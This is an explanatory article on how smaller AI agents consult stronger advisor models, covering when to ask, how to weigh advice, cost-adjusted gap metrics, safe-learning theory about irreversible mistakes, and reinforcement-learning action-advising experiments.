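# How weaker AI agents use stronger advisor models: asking, trusting and learning from advice

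## What an advisor is, and the four decisions an executor faces

An advisor is a language model that guides another model through a task without doing any of the work itself. The other model, called the executor, uses the tools, takes every action and delivers the result. The executor is usually smaller and cheaper than the advisor. A consultation is one request for advice and the reply to it. Developers pair models this way mostly to save money. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus costs more than fifty times as much as its Claude 3 Haiku, and many steps of a long task are routine enough for the cheaper model to handle alone.

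An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action through a tool, such as opening a file or running a test, reads the result, and chooses its next action. Suppose a small coding agent has to repair an online shop whose invoices show wrong totals. It reads the code and runs the tests. One test fails, and the bug could be in either the module that calculates discounts or the module that rounds amounts to whole cents. The agent sends a larger model the failing test and both files, and asks how to tell which module is wrong. The larger model doesn't touch the files itself. It replies that the bug is probably in the rounding module, and recommends printing the amount as it passes between the two modules. The agent does so and finds that the amount is already wrong when it leaves the discount module. It then repairs that module, reruns the tests, and submits the result.

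An executor faces four decisions: when to ask the advisor, what to ask, how much of the advice to believe, and what to keep from it. The fourth is still open when the tests pass.

The agent could have asked before it had opened anything, when the advisor would have had little information, or after spending an hour editing the wrong module. An agent can better choose when to ask if it knows when it is likely to be wrong. This depends on calibration, the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers at 70% confidence, about seventy of them are correct. Calibration alone is not enough to decide when to ask, because an unsure executor may recover unaided and a confident one may still benefit from advice, as Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ask Your Advisor*. In their account, the decision depends on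 whether consulting the advisor at that point improves the final outcome enough to justify the price.

The agent had to choose what to ask. It asked for a way to find the faulty module, and got a test it could run. If it had asked which module was at fault, the advisor could only have guessed, and in this case would have guessed wrong. The agent also had to choose what to send with the question. A language model can take account only of what is in its context window, the limited stretch of text (instructions, files, earlier messages, tool output) that it reads before it writes. An advisor that receives the failing test but not the discount module cannot find the fault in that module. Some commercial products make this choice for the executor. The tool described in Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, for instance, always sends the advisor the full transcript.

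The reply contained a useful method and a mistaken suspicion, and the agent had to treat them differently. Whether an executor acts on advice it has received is called uptake. More uptake is not always better, because an agent that simply believed the larger model would have acted on the suspicion and rewritten the rounding code. The larger model knows more about software in general, but only the agent can run this program, so the agent need not defer to the larger model's opinion.

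When the session ends, the context window is cleared. If the same shop breaks again next month, the agent starts with no trace of the advice unless it was saved. The advice can be kept in a written note that the agent reads at the start of later sessions. Developers can also train the agent, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds to text. They can do this by showing the model good examples to imitate, or by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Distillation means transferring a stronger model's skill to a weaker one so that the gain lasts after the stronger one is gone, though researchers disagree about whether notes and dialogue count.

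*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, manuscript dated 2027) uses the term "distillation" broadly. It treats an agent as a model, a set of reusable artifacts such as memories and small programs, and a harness, which is the surrounding software that assembles the context, calls the tools and handles retries. Transferred knowledge can be stored in any of the three. The survey's running example shows why keeping everything would be a mistake. A strong coding agent has to adapt a program to a new release of a library. It replaces a removed function throughout the code, breaks something else, undoes the change, and then writes a narrow wrapper that passes all the tests. Most of the record of that session is specific to that program and that update, so someone or something has to extract the part worth passing on, which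 is a debugging strategy.

### Consultation, routing, cascades and delegation

Consultation is one of several ways to combine a cheap model with an expensive one. Researchers have written more about the others, and the differences among these methods matter when we use results from one as evidence about another.

With routing, a program reads the bug report and picks one model to do the whole repair. Ong and colleagues trained routers on records of which of two models people had preferred. The router estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's, and sends the request to the strong model if that probability reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold saves money and lowers quality. The router chooses before any work begins, so it would have had to judge the invoice bug from its description, which doesn't show that the repair depends on a choice between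 two modules.

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) defines a cascade as a system in which the smaller model tries first and a larger one is used only if the first response is estimated to be inadequate. In the shop example, the small agent would have submitted a repair, perhaps to the wrong module, and a failed check would have sent the whole job to the large model. The operator would then pay for two attempts. Moslem and Kelleher note that working systems often mix routing with cascading, so the two are less distinct in practice.

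In delegation, the strong model is in charge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual form, in which an orchestrator model analyses the task, divides it into subtasks, assigns each to a worker model and merges the results. The workers may be small and cheap, but none of them is responsible for the whole task. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), which announced a commercial advisor tool, presents consultation as the reverse of this pattern, with the small model running the task and calling on the large one when it needs to.

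In consultation, by definition, the weaker model keeps the task, but it does not have to decide for itself when to ask. Sowietzki and colleagues built a separate controller, ARIA, that watches the executor's progress and decides at certain points whether to bring in the advisor. ARIA makes one of the four decisions, but this is still consultation because the executor does the reasoning, uses the tools and submits the answer.

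When a router sends a task to the strong model, the result is the strong model's own work. When a weaker executor stays in charge and consults the strong model, the executor's judgement limits the gain at every stage. It may fail to notice that it needs help, leave out an important fact when it asks, carry out a good plan badly, or ignore the advice. Sowietzki and colleagues sorted the failures that remained under ARIA on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, and in 58% of them the main fault was that the executor ignored input it had been given. A language model did the sorting, but human reviewers checked a sample and confirmed that the executor had received relevant advice and had not acted on it. Good timing did not ensure that the executor used the advice, so a system can solve one of these problems and still fail on the other.

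### Measuring the gain, and its cost

The standard measure of success for such a pair is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (pair − executor) / (advisor − executor)

Each term is a success rate on the same tasks. For example, if the executor solves 40% of the tasks alone, the advisor solves 80% alone, and the executor with access to the advisor solves 60%, then the pair has gained 20 of a possible 40 percentage points, or half the gap.

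The formula comes from work on training a strong model on a weak model's imperfect labels, where it measures how much of its potential the strong model retains. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the formula in a post on its own experiments and credits it to Burns and colleagues, whose set-up those experiments follow. Ong and colleagues used the same ratio for routers, and Sowietzki and colleagues adopted it from Ong and colleagues for consultation.

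The ratio can fall below zero. On a customer-service benchmark, Sowietzki and colleagues found that an executor given advice only at the outset scored 70.0%, against 72.5% without any, which is about minus 10% of the gap (and may be little more than noise). The ratio can in principle exceed one, if two models together solve tasks that neither solves alone. It also makes small gains look large when the models are close in ability. If an executor scores 78%, an advisor 80% and the pair 79%, the pair also recovers half the gap, but the advice adds only one success per hundred tasks. Anyone who reports the ratio should therefore include the two underlying success rates.

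Cost matters too. Ong and colleagues observe that a router which always picks the strong model recovers the entire performance gap but saves nothing. An executor that consults its advisor at every step can also recover most of the gap, and may cost more than the advisor alone. On the customer-service benchmark, a cascade called AutoMix succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared with 98.3% for the advisor alone. By the formula, it recovered 97% of the gap, but it cost $24.98 to run, while the advisor alone cost $22.50. Someone who saw only the success rates could have chosen AutoMix, even though the advisor alone was cheaper and slightly more reliable.

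Sowietzki and colleagues deal with this by measuring cost in the same way as success. Their cost share is the pair's extra cost over the executor alone, divided by the advisor's extra cost over the executor alone. If the executor in the invented example costs $1 per task, the advisor $5 and the pair $2, the cost share is one quarter. Recovering half the gap for a quarter of the extra money is a good bargain, because sending a random half of the tasks to the advisor would also recover half the gap, on average, but for half the extra money. A pair has to beat that random mixture to show that its consultations are useful, and AutoMix failed to beat it.

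Besides the coin toss, advice should be compared with extra effort, since the same executor might do as well without advice if it worked longer on each task. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) tests this with a financial agent that reads written advice from a specially trained advisor. The advised agent cost 23% more per query than the agent without advice, but 37% less than the same agent in its high-effort setting, and it scored higher than the high-effort version. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs in all, and found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most cases. Developers still have reason to keep spending, however, if scores leave out cost. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) credits an earlier paper by Kapoor and others with the warning that agents can then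 make unlimited model calls for tiny gains.

### Where the evidence comes from

Research on the four decisions draws on very different kinds of sources. Theoretical work derives what an ideal executor would do under stated assumptions. Its conclusions are certain if the assumptions hold, but some of those assumptions plainly don't hold for language models. For example, a rule to ask whenever the chance of error exceeds a threshold is of limited use to an executor that misjudges that chance.

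The oldest experiments use simulated learners. In action advising, a reinforcement-learning setting, a teacher program tells a student program which action to take, usually a limited number of times, while the student learns a game or a similar task. Researchers can easily repeat these experiments many times and control everything in them. But the advice is a single move, which the student can copy without interpreting it, whereas a language model that receives a paragraph of suggestions about its code has to work out what they mean.

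Controlled tests of language models come closer to actual use. A good one changes one thing at a time. Sowietzki and colleagues, for example, compared their controller with a version that consulted at random moments about as often, so that a difference in success would reflect the timing of advice more than its amount. These tests are expensive and tend to be small. Theirs used one pair of Google models, with the executor set to low reasoning effort and the advisor to high, so the gap between the two reflects the settings as well as the models. The software test set had fifty tasks, so a single task moves the score of one run by two points, and they averaged three runs.

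Companies that sell advisor tools also publish measurements, often on more tasks than academic groups can afford, but their comparisons are hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its Sonnet model solved 2.7 percentage points more of a 300-problem coding benchmark with a stronger advisor than alone, at 11.9% lower cost per task. According to a footnote, the model used adaptive thinking when working alone, but with the advisor it had thinking switched off and used a system prompt that Anthropic recommends for coding with the tool. The 2.7-point gain is therefore the combined effect of the advisor, the prompt and the thinking setting.

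## What theory says about when to ask and how much to believe

An executor should consult its advisor when it expects the advice to be worth more than it costs. To work out what advice is worth, let p be the executor's chance of success if it carries on alone, q its chance if it acts on the advice, and u the probability of uptake. Let V be the value of a success and c the cost of the consultation, including any delay. If the executor ignores the advice, its chance of success stays at p, so asking is worth

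u × q × V + (1 − u) × p × V − c

while carrying on alone is worth p × V. Subtracting one from the other gives the asking rule, which is to consult when

u × (q − p) × V > c

or when the probability of uptake, times the expected improvement, times the value of success, exceeds the cost.

Suppose a correct repair of the invoice bug is worth $20 and a consultation costs 30 cents. The small agent would succeed 50% of the time alone and 70% of the time if it acted on advice, which it does 60% of the time. A consultation is then worth 0.6 × 0.2 × $20 = $2.40, so the agent should ask. On another $20 job, the agent would succeed 97% of the time alone and 98% of the time if it acted on advice. A consultation is then worth only 0.6 × 0.01 × $20 = $0.12, so the agent should work alone.

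Because the rule multiplies its terms, a consultation has little value if any of them is close to zero. An executor that ignores all advice gains nothing from even an excellent advisor, and a very unsure executor gains nothing if the advisor can't solve the problem either. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) describes a controller that asks only when a cautious estimate of the advice's value exceeds its price. Even in an unfamiliar situation, an agent needs no advice if every plausible estimate favours the same action.

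In this rule, the improvement q − p has to be the average over the cases in which the executor would act on the advice. This average is higher than the average over all advice if the executor is good at rejecting bad advice, and may be negative if the executor tends to accept advice that is confident but wrong. The rule treats each consultation separately, so an executor with only three left should add the value of the later consultation it gives up to the price of each one. Storing advice makes a consultation more worthwhile, because the executor can benefit from the same advice repeatedly. Shihab and colleagues show that, in a recurring situation, the value of advice grows in proportion to the number of times the agent reuses it. For example, advice that costs 30 cents and saves 5 cents per use has paid for itself by the sixth use.

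### Knowing which questions to ask about

The expected improvement varies by question, and an executor can use this only if it can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong. For example, on a set of questions with two possible answers each, the executor might be right 95% of the time on half and 55% on the other half, while the advisor is right 85% of the time on both halves.

| What the executor does | Easy half | Hard half | All questions |
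|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Always follows the advisor | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Follows the advisor only on the hard half | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| Follows the advisor on a random half | 90% | 70% | 80% |

An executor that follows the advisor only when it is unsure scores 90%, better than either model alone. It recovers 150% of the performance gap with half as many consultations as an executor that always asks. Following the advisor adds 30 percentage points on the hard half but subtracts 10 on the easy half, so the executor should keep its own answers on the easy half even if advice is free.

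If the executor can't tell the halves apart and follows the advisor on a random half of the questions, it spends the same money and scores 80%. In general, an executor that places a share s of each half correctly scores (70 + 20s)%. It has to sort three quarters of the questions correctly to match an executor that always follows the advisor. If it sorts fewer than one quarter correctly, because it is most confident where it is weakest, it does worse than if it had never asked.

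Good calibration on average isn't enough for an executor to choose when to ask. One that gets 75% of this set right and reports 75% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but to choose well it needs high confidence on the questions it gets right and low confidence on the ones it gets wrong. If it is overconfident and reports 95% on every question, it has no reason to follow an advisor that is right 85% of the time, so its accuracy stays at 75%.

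### How far one answer should move a belief

So far the executor has either followed the advisor or ignored it. Often it also has other evidence, such as a test result, and needs to know how much the advisor's answer should change its confidence. Bayes' rule gives the size of that change and is easiest to state in odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. An executor that is 60% sure has odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5.

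Suppose that the advisor is right with probability r on a two-option question. If the executor's answer is right, the advisor contradicts it with probability 1 − r. If the executor's answer is wrong, the other option must be right, and the advisor picks it with probability r. A contrary answer therefore multiplies the executor's odds by (1 − r) / r, and an agreeing answer multiplies them by r / (1 − r). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

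log-odds after = log-odds before ± ln(r / (1 − r))

with a plus sign if the advisor agrees and a minus sign if it disagrees. The last term is the weight of the advisor's answer. It is 1.735 for an advisor that is right 85% of the time and zero for one that guesses.

An executor that is 60% sure of its answer starts with log-odds of 0.405. If the advisor that is right 85% of the time gives a contrary answer, the log-odds fall to −1.33, or a probability of about 21%, so the executor should switch to the advisor's answer. If the advisor had agreed, the executor's confidence would have risen to 89%. An executor that starts out 95% sure should drop to 77% confidence when the same advisor contradicts it. It should keep its answer, but it has more reason to run another test.

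This calculation assumes that the two models make their mistakes independently. In practice, a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the other. Suppose the advisor in the table is right on 99% of the easy half and 71% of the hard half, which still averages 85%. An executor that follows the advisor only on the hard half then scores 83% instead of 90%, while one that always follows it still scores 85%. Advice on a hard question raises the executor's chance of being right by 16 points instead of 30. The executor should also trust the advice less on hard questions. If it is 55% sure of an answer to a hard question and the advisor disagrees, its confidence should fall to 33%. Using the advisor's average accuracy would lower that confidence too far, to 18%.

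Two models can also share specific mistakes, for example because they learned from the same erroneous text, which makes it riskier to treat the advisor's agreement as confirmation. The executor that is right 60% of the time and the advisor that is right 85% of the time would both be wrong on 6% of questions if their errors were independent. If they are both wrong on 12%, agreement should raise the executor's confidence to only 83%, instead of 89%. Disagreement becomes rarer but should lower the executor's confidence further than before, to about 10%. Sending the advisor the executor's full transcript may create more shared errors if the advisor picks up a false assumption from it.

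The same applies to asking one advisor twice. Shihab and colleagues observe that repeated calls with the same prompt tend to reproduce the same error instead of behaving like independent draws. If an executor is 95% sure of its answer and treats two contrary replies as independent, its confidence drops to 37% and it gives up the answer. If the second reply only repeats the first, its confidence should drop only to 77%, and it should keep the answer.

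The executor may also not know how reliable its advisor is. For a single two-option answer, it can use its average estimate of r. If it thinks the advisor is equally likely to be right 95% or 55% of the time, it should treat the answer as coming from an advisor that is right 75% of the time. If it knows nothing about the advisor, the average is one half and the answer should not change its belief. The executor can improve its estimate by checking past answers, as in *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026), a memory of advisors' reliability in which each advisor's estimate starts at one half.

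An executor can also learn about an advisor's reliability from answers it hasn't checked. Suppose the executor is 95% sure of something, and an advisor equally likely to be 95% or 55% reliable contradicts it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the advisor is the 95% reliable kind falls from 50% to 17%. This inference is sound if the executor's 95% confidence is justified. An overconfident executor would make the same inference every time the advisor corrected it, and soon stop listening to a good advisor.

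### Irreversible mistakes

The asking rule counts a failure as the loss of one success. An agent that deletes the only copy of a shop's order records loses much more, because no later work can bring them back. Most learning algorithms with mathematical guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable. They try each action to see what it does and rely on later gains to make up for early losses.

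*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of why trial and error isn't enough. An agent earns one point per round as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it enters what Kosoy calls a trap, a state where it earns nothing for ever. In a second environment, a and b have swapped roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in cannot be sure of doing well, however clever it is. It needs outside information, which an advisor can supply.

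Theorists measure performance in such problems by regret, which is the reward a reference policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. They usually want regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. When the agent has an advisor, they also want the number of questions to grow more slowly than the number of steps, so that the agent asks for help less and less often.

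In Kosoy's setting, the agent either acts or delegates on each round. If it delegates, the advisor takes the action itself, rather than only recommending one, and the agent watches. Kosoy assumes a finite number of states, actions and hypotheses, where each hypothesis describes both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. She also assumes the advisor is "sane", which means it never enters a trap and takes the best long-term action with at least some small probability. The advisor can otherwise be mediocre. If no action is dangerous, even an advisor that acts at random is sane, although an agent that always delegated to it would do badly.

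The algorithm treats any action that the advisor might take as safe, since a sane advisor never enters a trap. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it currently seems, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it delegates to the advisor if there is any hypothesis it still considers under which the advisor would never take that action. It drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely so that it doesn't have to delegate because of remote possibilities.

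The number of delegations is limited because the agent learns from each one. It delegates only when plausible hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so the advisor's action is informative. The agent starts with finite uncertainty, equal to ln N for N equally likely hypotheses, and each delegation removes at least a certain amount on average. If the agent plans over H steps, the bound on delegations grows as H^(1/4), so it only doubles when the horizon is sixteen times as long. Total regret grows as H^(3/4).

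*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes another agent that keeps a set of hypotheses about its mentor (as this literature often calls the advisor). The agent defers more often when there is a greater chance that the mentor could earn much more reward than the agent could. This resembles the improvement term in the asking rule.

Such methods need a list of hypotheses that includes the truth, and updating the probabilities of those hypotheses is often impractical in a complex environment. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) instead uses similarity between situations. At each of T steps, the agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who tells it what the mentor would do. The payoff for a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product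 of the payoffs, which is its chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in reality one can observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

Multiplying the payoffs sets a much stricter standard. An agent that takes a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a thousand steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the total regret, not just the average, to fall to zero as the number of steps T grows.

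Their main assumption is local generalization. If the mentor would take an action in one situation, that action is almost as safe as the mentor's own choice in a similar situation. The extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. Plaut and colleagues prove that this assumption is not enough on its own, because an agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than T can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

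The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer about another. There are more sections than the agent has questions, but far fewer sections than steps. The agent has to guess in most sections, and a fixed share of those guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess carries a small risk, but the agent takes that risk so many times that disaster becomes nearly certain.

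The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy is also simple enough to learn, which in the paper means that it belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension or finite Littlestone dimension. These are two standard measures of how many different patterns of behaviour a class can produce. In the VC case, the inputs must also not be too concentrated in any one region. The agent follows a standard learning algorithm that gives more weight to policies that have predicted the mentor's answers well. It asks the mentor at random moments to keep learning, and also whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

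The learning algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Together they bring the total regret to zero as T grows. The number of questions stays limited because, after enough of them, most new situations are close to an earlier one.

An agent could avoid catastrophe and still achieve nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to an agent that must also earn reward, in an environment with infinitely many states and some irreversible moves. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into a trap keeps falling further behind the mentor for the rest of the run.

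The proof builds the agent in stages. It starts with an ordinary learning algorithm that sees the right answer at every step, and shows that the algorithm still works if it sees the answer only at random moments. Making the algorithm also ask in unfamiliar situations makes it safe. The last stage shows that any agent guaranteed to be safe in this sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. This stage splits the regret into the loss from ending up in worse states than the mentor and the loss from choosing worse actions in those states, and shows that the safety guarantee keeps both small.

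This approach requires many questions. In the 2025 paper, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps the agent takes and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, an agent that takes a million steps asks about 32,000 questions if n is 1, about 530,000 if n is 10, and about 930,000 if n is 100. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that both grow almost as fast as T when n is large, and suggest giving the agent some initial data so that it doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

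Kosoy's agent can learn to do much better than its advisor, as long as the advisor is safe, but only in a finite world. The agent in the 2025 paper can handle situations it has never seen before, but is only guaranteed to do about as well as its mentor.

An agent that has nobody to ask can sometimes avoid risk by doing nothing. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can either follow an existing policy, at the risk of an unlimited loss, or do nothing and receive zero. They show that an agent that always acts on its first input, however unfamiliar, can have infinite expected regret. Their algorithm acts only on inputs close enough to those the policy already handles well, and only where past results haven't shown that acting is harmful. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its average regret falls to zero. But if all the inputs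 are far from familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee this, because an agent that does nothing doesn't find out what would have happened if it had acted. A mentor solves this problem by letting the agent learn about a dangerous action without trying it.

### Where a language-model advisor breaks the assumptions

The mentors in these papers are mostly people, such as a doctor who supervises an AI surgeon. A language model differs from a human mentor in several ways that affect the guarantees.

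A language model advisor is not reliably safe. Kosoy's proof fails if the advisor ever enters a trap, because the agent treats whatever the advisor might do as safe. Plaut et al. allow an imperfect advisor, but guarantee only that the agent will be about as safe as the advisor. If a language model recommends a destructive command once in a thousand steps on average, an agent that matches it perfectly has only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps without running one.

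An advisor model also receives only a description of the environment's state, whereas the mentor in the theory responds to the true state. The model may give different answers to two descriptions of the same state.

In the theory, the mentor answers with a single action and the agent carries it out exactly, so the probability of uptake is always one. But a language-model executor may ignore the advice, as happened in many of the failures under ARIA.

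Plaut and colleagues also assume that the agent can compute exactly how far the current situation is from earlier ones. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. For a coding agent, the command to delete a test database may differ by one word from the command to delete the real one. A similarity measure based on wording would treat the two as nearly identical, so an agent familiar with the first would run the second without asking.

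All these guarantees also depend on the agent learning from every answer it gets. An executor that doesn't store its advisor's answers has to ask the same questions again in the next session.

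## Reinforcement-learning experiments with a limited supply of advice

Researchers first tested when advice is most useful in experiments on action advising, where a trained teacher program (the advisor) suggests actions to a student program (the executor) that is still learning a simple game. The teacher can give advice during only a small part of the student's training, so the problem is to choose when advice will help most.

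*Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) used two games. In Pac-Man, the student moves through a maze, collecting points and avoiding four ghosts. In Mountain Car, it drives an underpowered car up a slope by rocking back and forth to gain momentum. The teacher had already learned the game. It saw every state (the student's situation at each step) but not the student's internal workings. The student took the advised action and learned from the resulting reward in the usual way, so it could end up better than its teacher. In Pac-Man, the budget was 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of moves in one well-played game, while an unaided student needed 400 to 800 games to learn.

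Torrey and Taylor compared four rules for spending the budget:

- Under early advising, the teacher advises in every state from the start until the budget runs out.
- Under importance advising, it advises only in states where the choice of action matters enough.
- Under mistake correcting, the student announces its next action, and the teacher steps in only if the state is important and the action is wrong.
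- Predictive advising works in the same way, except that the teacher guesses the student's next action from its earlier play.

The teacher works out a state's importance from its action values. An action value Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total reward an agent will earn if it takes action a in state s and plays on from there. The importance of the state is the gap between the best and the worst action:

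I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose Pac-Man is at a junction, and the teacher expects 1,500 more points from going left, 1,450 from going up and 900 from going right, towards a ghost. The importance of this state is 1,500 − 900 = 600. In a quiet corridor where the two directions are worth 1,500 and 1,480, the importance is 20. With a threshold of 200, the teacher would give advice at the junction but not in the corridor.

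The junction also shows a weakness of the measure. The junction's importance comes almost entirely from the move towards the ghost, and a student that already avoids ghosts gains little from advice there. Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, tried measuring importance by the variance of all the action values and by their average distance from the mean. In Pac-Man, neither did significantly better than the simple gap. Finding out what the student was about to do helped more.

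In Pac-Man, students learned fastest with mistake correcting, and importance advising was slightly but consistently better than early advising. Predictive advising matched or nearly matched mistake correcting when teacher and student perceived the game in the same way, although 14% to 21% of the predictions were wrong. Predictive advising lost its advantage in Mountain Car, where the teacher correctly predicted only about half of the student's actions. Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each pairing and reported the best, which favours the three threshold-based rules over early advising.

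A weaker teacher could still help. Torrey and Taylor gave some agents a cruder description of the maze than others. After training, agents with the cruder description scored about 2,600 points on average, and those with the better one scored 3,800. When the lower-scoring agents taught students that had the better description, the students learned faster and went on to outscore their teachers. But this worked only when the teacher used its advice on actual or predicted mistakes. Under the other two rules, the students learned no faster than without a teacher.

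Bad advice can also teach a lasting habit. Taylor and colleagues ran a duel from StarCraft with a budget of 50 pieces of advice. The student loses 0.3 points per step and can earn about 20 points at best, by shooting its enemy from behind a barrier. With a half-trained teacher, students learned to get themselves killed quickly. Dying quickly scores about −15, much better than the −300 for wandering until time runs out, but learning to do it made the winning strategy harder to discover. A teacher's average score may not be enough to identify a good one. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) found in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the variation in a teacher's scores relative to their average also mattered when choosing whose advice to use.

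### Letting the student ask

All four rules require the teacher to watch every move until the budget is gone, which takes a lot of a person's time or a large model's compute. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (2016), Amir, Kamar and colleagues let the Pac-Man student decide when to ask. In one version, it asked when its own action values were far apart, which suggested that the state was important. In others, it asked when the values were close together, which suggested uncertainty, or when the state was unlike any it had visited.

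All of these rules worked better than no advice, but none worked as well as a teacher that watched constantly and corrected important mistakes. After 200 games with that teacher, students averaged 3,056 points, compared with 2,688 under the next best rule. However, the teacher had to examine about 72,000 states, compared with at most 6,400 when the student asked for advice. A beginner is poor at estimating what matters, so it often asks at the wrong time.

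Amir and colleagues then had the student and teacher share the decision about when to use advice. The student called for attention when a state looked important to it, and the teacher examined the state and decided whether to give advice. Students did about as well as when the teacher watched constantly, and the teacher examined 11% fewer states, though the teaching lasted about 50 games longer. The reduction was much larger when students had practised longer before the teaching began. Students that called for attention at random half the time did worse and took up more of the teacher's attention.

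Calling for attention when the action values were close together did even worse than calling at random. Two actions can have similar values because the student doesn't know which is better, or because the choice makes no difference. Another approach measures how much the student still has to learn about a state. In *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues gave the student's neural network five output layers, each of which estimates the action values separately. The layers start from different random settings, so their estimates differ at first and converge as the student gains experience. The student asks for advice when the variance among the estimates is above a threshold.

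In a simple grid world, this student did as well with less advice as one that received importance advice. In the video game Pong, it did better than students advised at random or by importance, again with less advice. The Pong comparison used only 20 runs, and the published error bands show 60% confidence intervals, so the size of that lead is uncertain.

*Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020) points out that uncertainty estimates of this kind change only as fast as the network learns, so they lag behind the advice the student has already received and are an imprecise guide to what it still needs. The same paper calls early advising a strong baseline, because early experience has more influence on how a deep network learns. *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that a student that follows its teacher for a long unbroken stretch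 is more likely to reach critical states that it would rarely find alone.

### Language models as teachers

In two studies from 2026, a language model advises a small game-playing policy, the learned rule that picks an agent's actions. The language model has far more general knowledge than the policy, but it isn't necessarily better at the game.

In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for FrozenLake, a grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. They then consulted a language model only when the policy's uncertainty was high. To measure uncertainty, they ran the policy's network 100 times on the same state, each time with a random fifth of its units switched off. Each run gives a probability for every move. The uncertainty score combines how much the runs differ from their average with how evenly each run spreads probability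 across the moves.

The two parts add up to the entropy of the average probabilities p̄, which is −Σ p̄(a) ln p̄(a). The score therefore cannot distinguish an agent that doesn't know which move is best from one that has found two equally good moves. If half the runs give "left" a probability of 1 and the other half give "down" a probability of 1, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69. The score is also 0.69 if every run gives each move a probability of 0.5, although either move may then be fine.

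When the score exceeds a threshold, the language model receives a description of the nearby squares, the goal's position and the policy's proposed move. It replies with one move, which the agent makes. Monteiro and colleagues tested seven Qwen models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on new maps of the size the policy had trained on and on smaller maps. The table gives the share of 100 attempts that reached the goal, for a policy trained on 8×8 maps.

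| Advisor | 8×8 maps | 4×4 maps | 7×7 maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5B | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.5B | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 3B | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7B | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 14B | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| 32B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 72B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

On the familiar size, no advisor improved on the policy, and asking the 3B model lowered the success rate from 79% to 71%. That drop could be partly due to chance. The successful advisors had mostly just approved the policy's moves. For instance, the agent paid to consult the 0.5B model on 59% of steps, but that model proposed a different move in only about 0.1% of cases.

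On the smaller maps, the policy failed on its own but succeeded with advice from the two largest models. Monteiro and colleagues credit the combination of policy and language model, since language models without the policy had scored near zero on the test maps of familiar size. But on the smaller maps the uncertainty score was above the threshold at every step, so the agent always asked for advice. These results show that a large enough model can guide a failing policy, but they provide no evidence that the agent can pick the right moments to ask.

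### Estimating whether a call will raise the return

Shihab and colleagues tried to estimate the value of each call directly, before making it. Their controller first predicts which replies the advisor might give, and how likely each one is, including a reply that the program cannot read. For each possible reply it works out what the agent would then do. The agent follows a suggested move only if a cautious estimate of that move's value comes close enough to the most optimistic estimate for any move, and if the move also looks at least as good as the agent's own choice. The controller then computes

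expected gain = Σ P(reply) × value(action after that reply) − value(action without a call)

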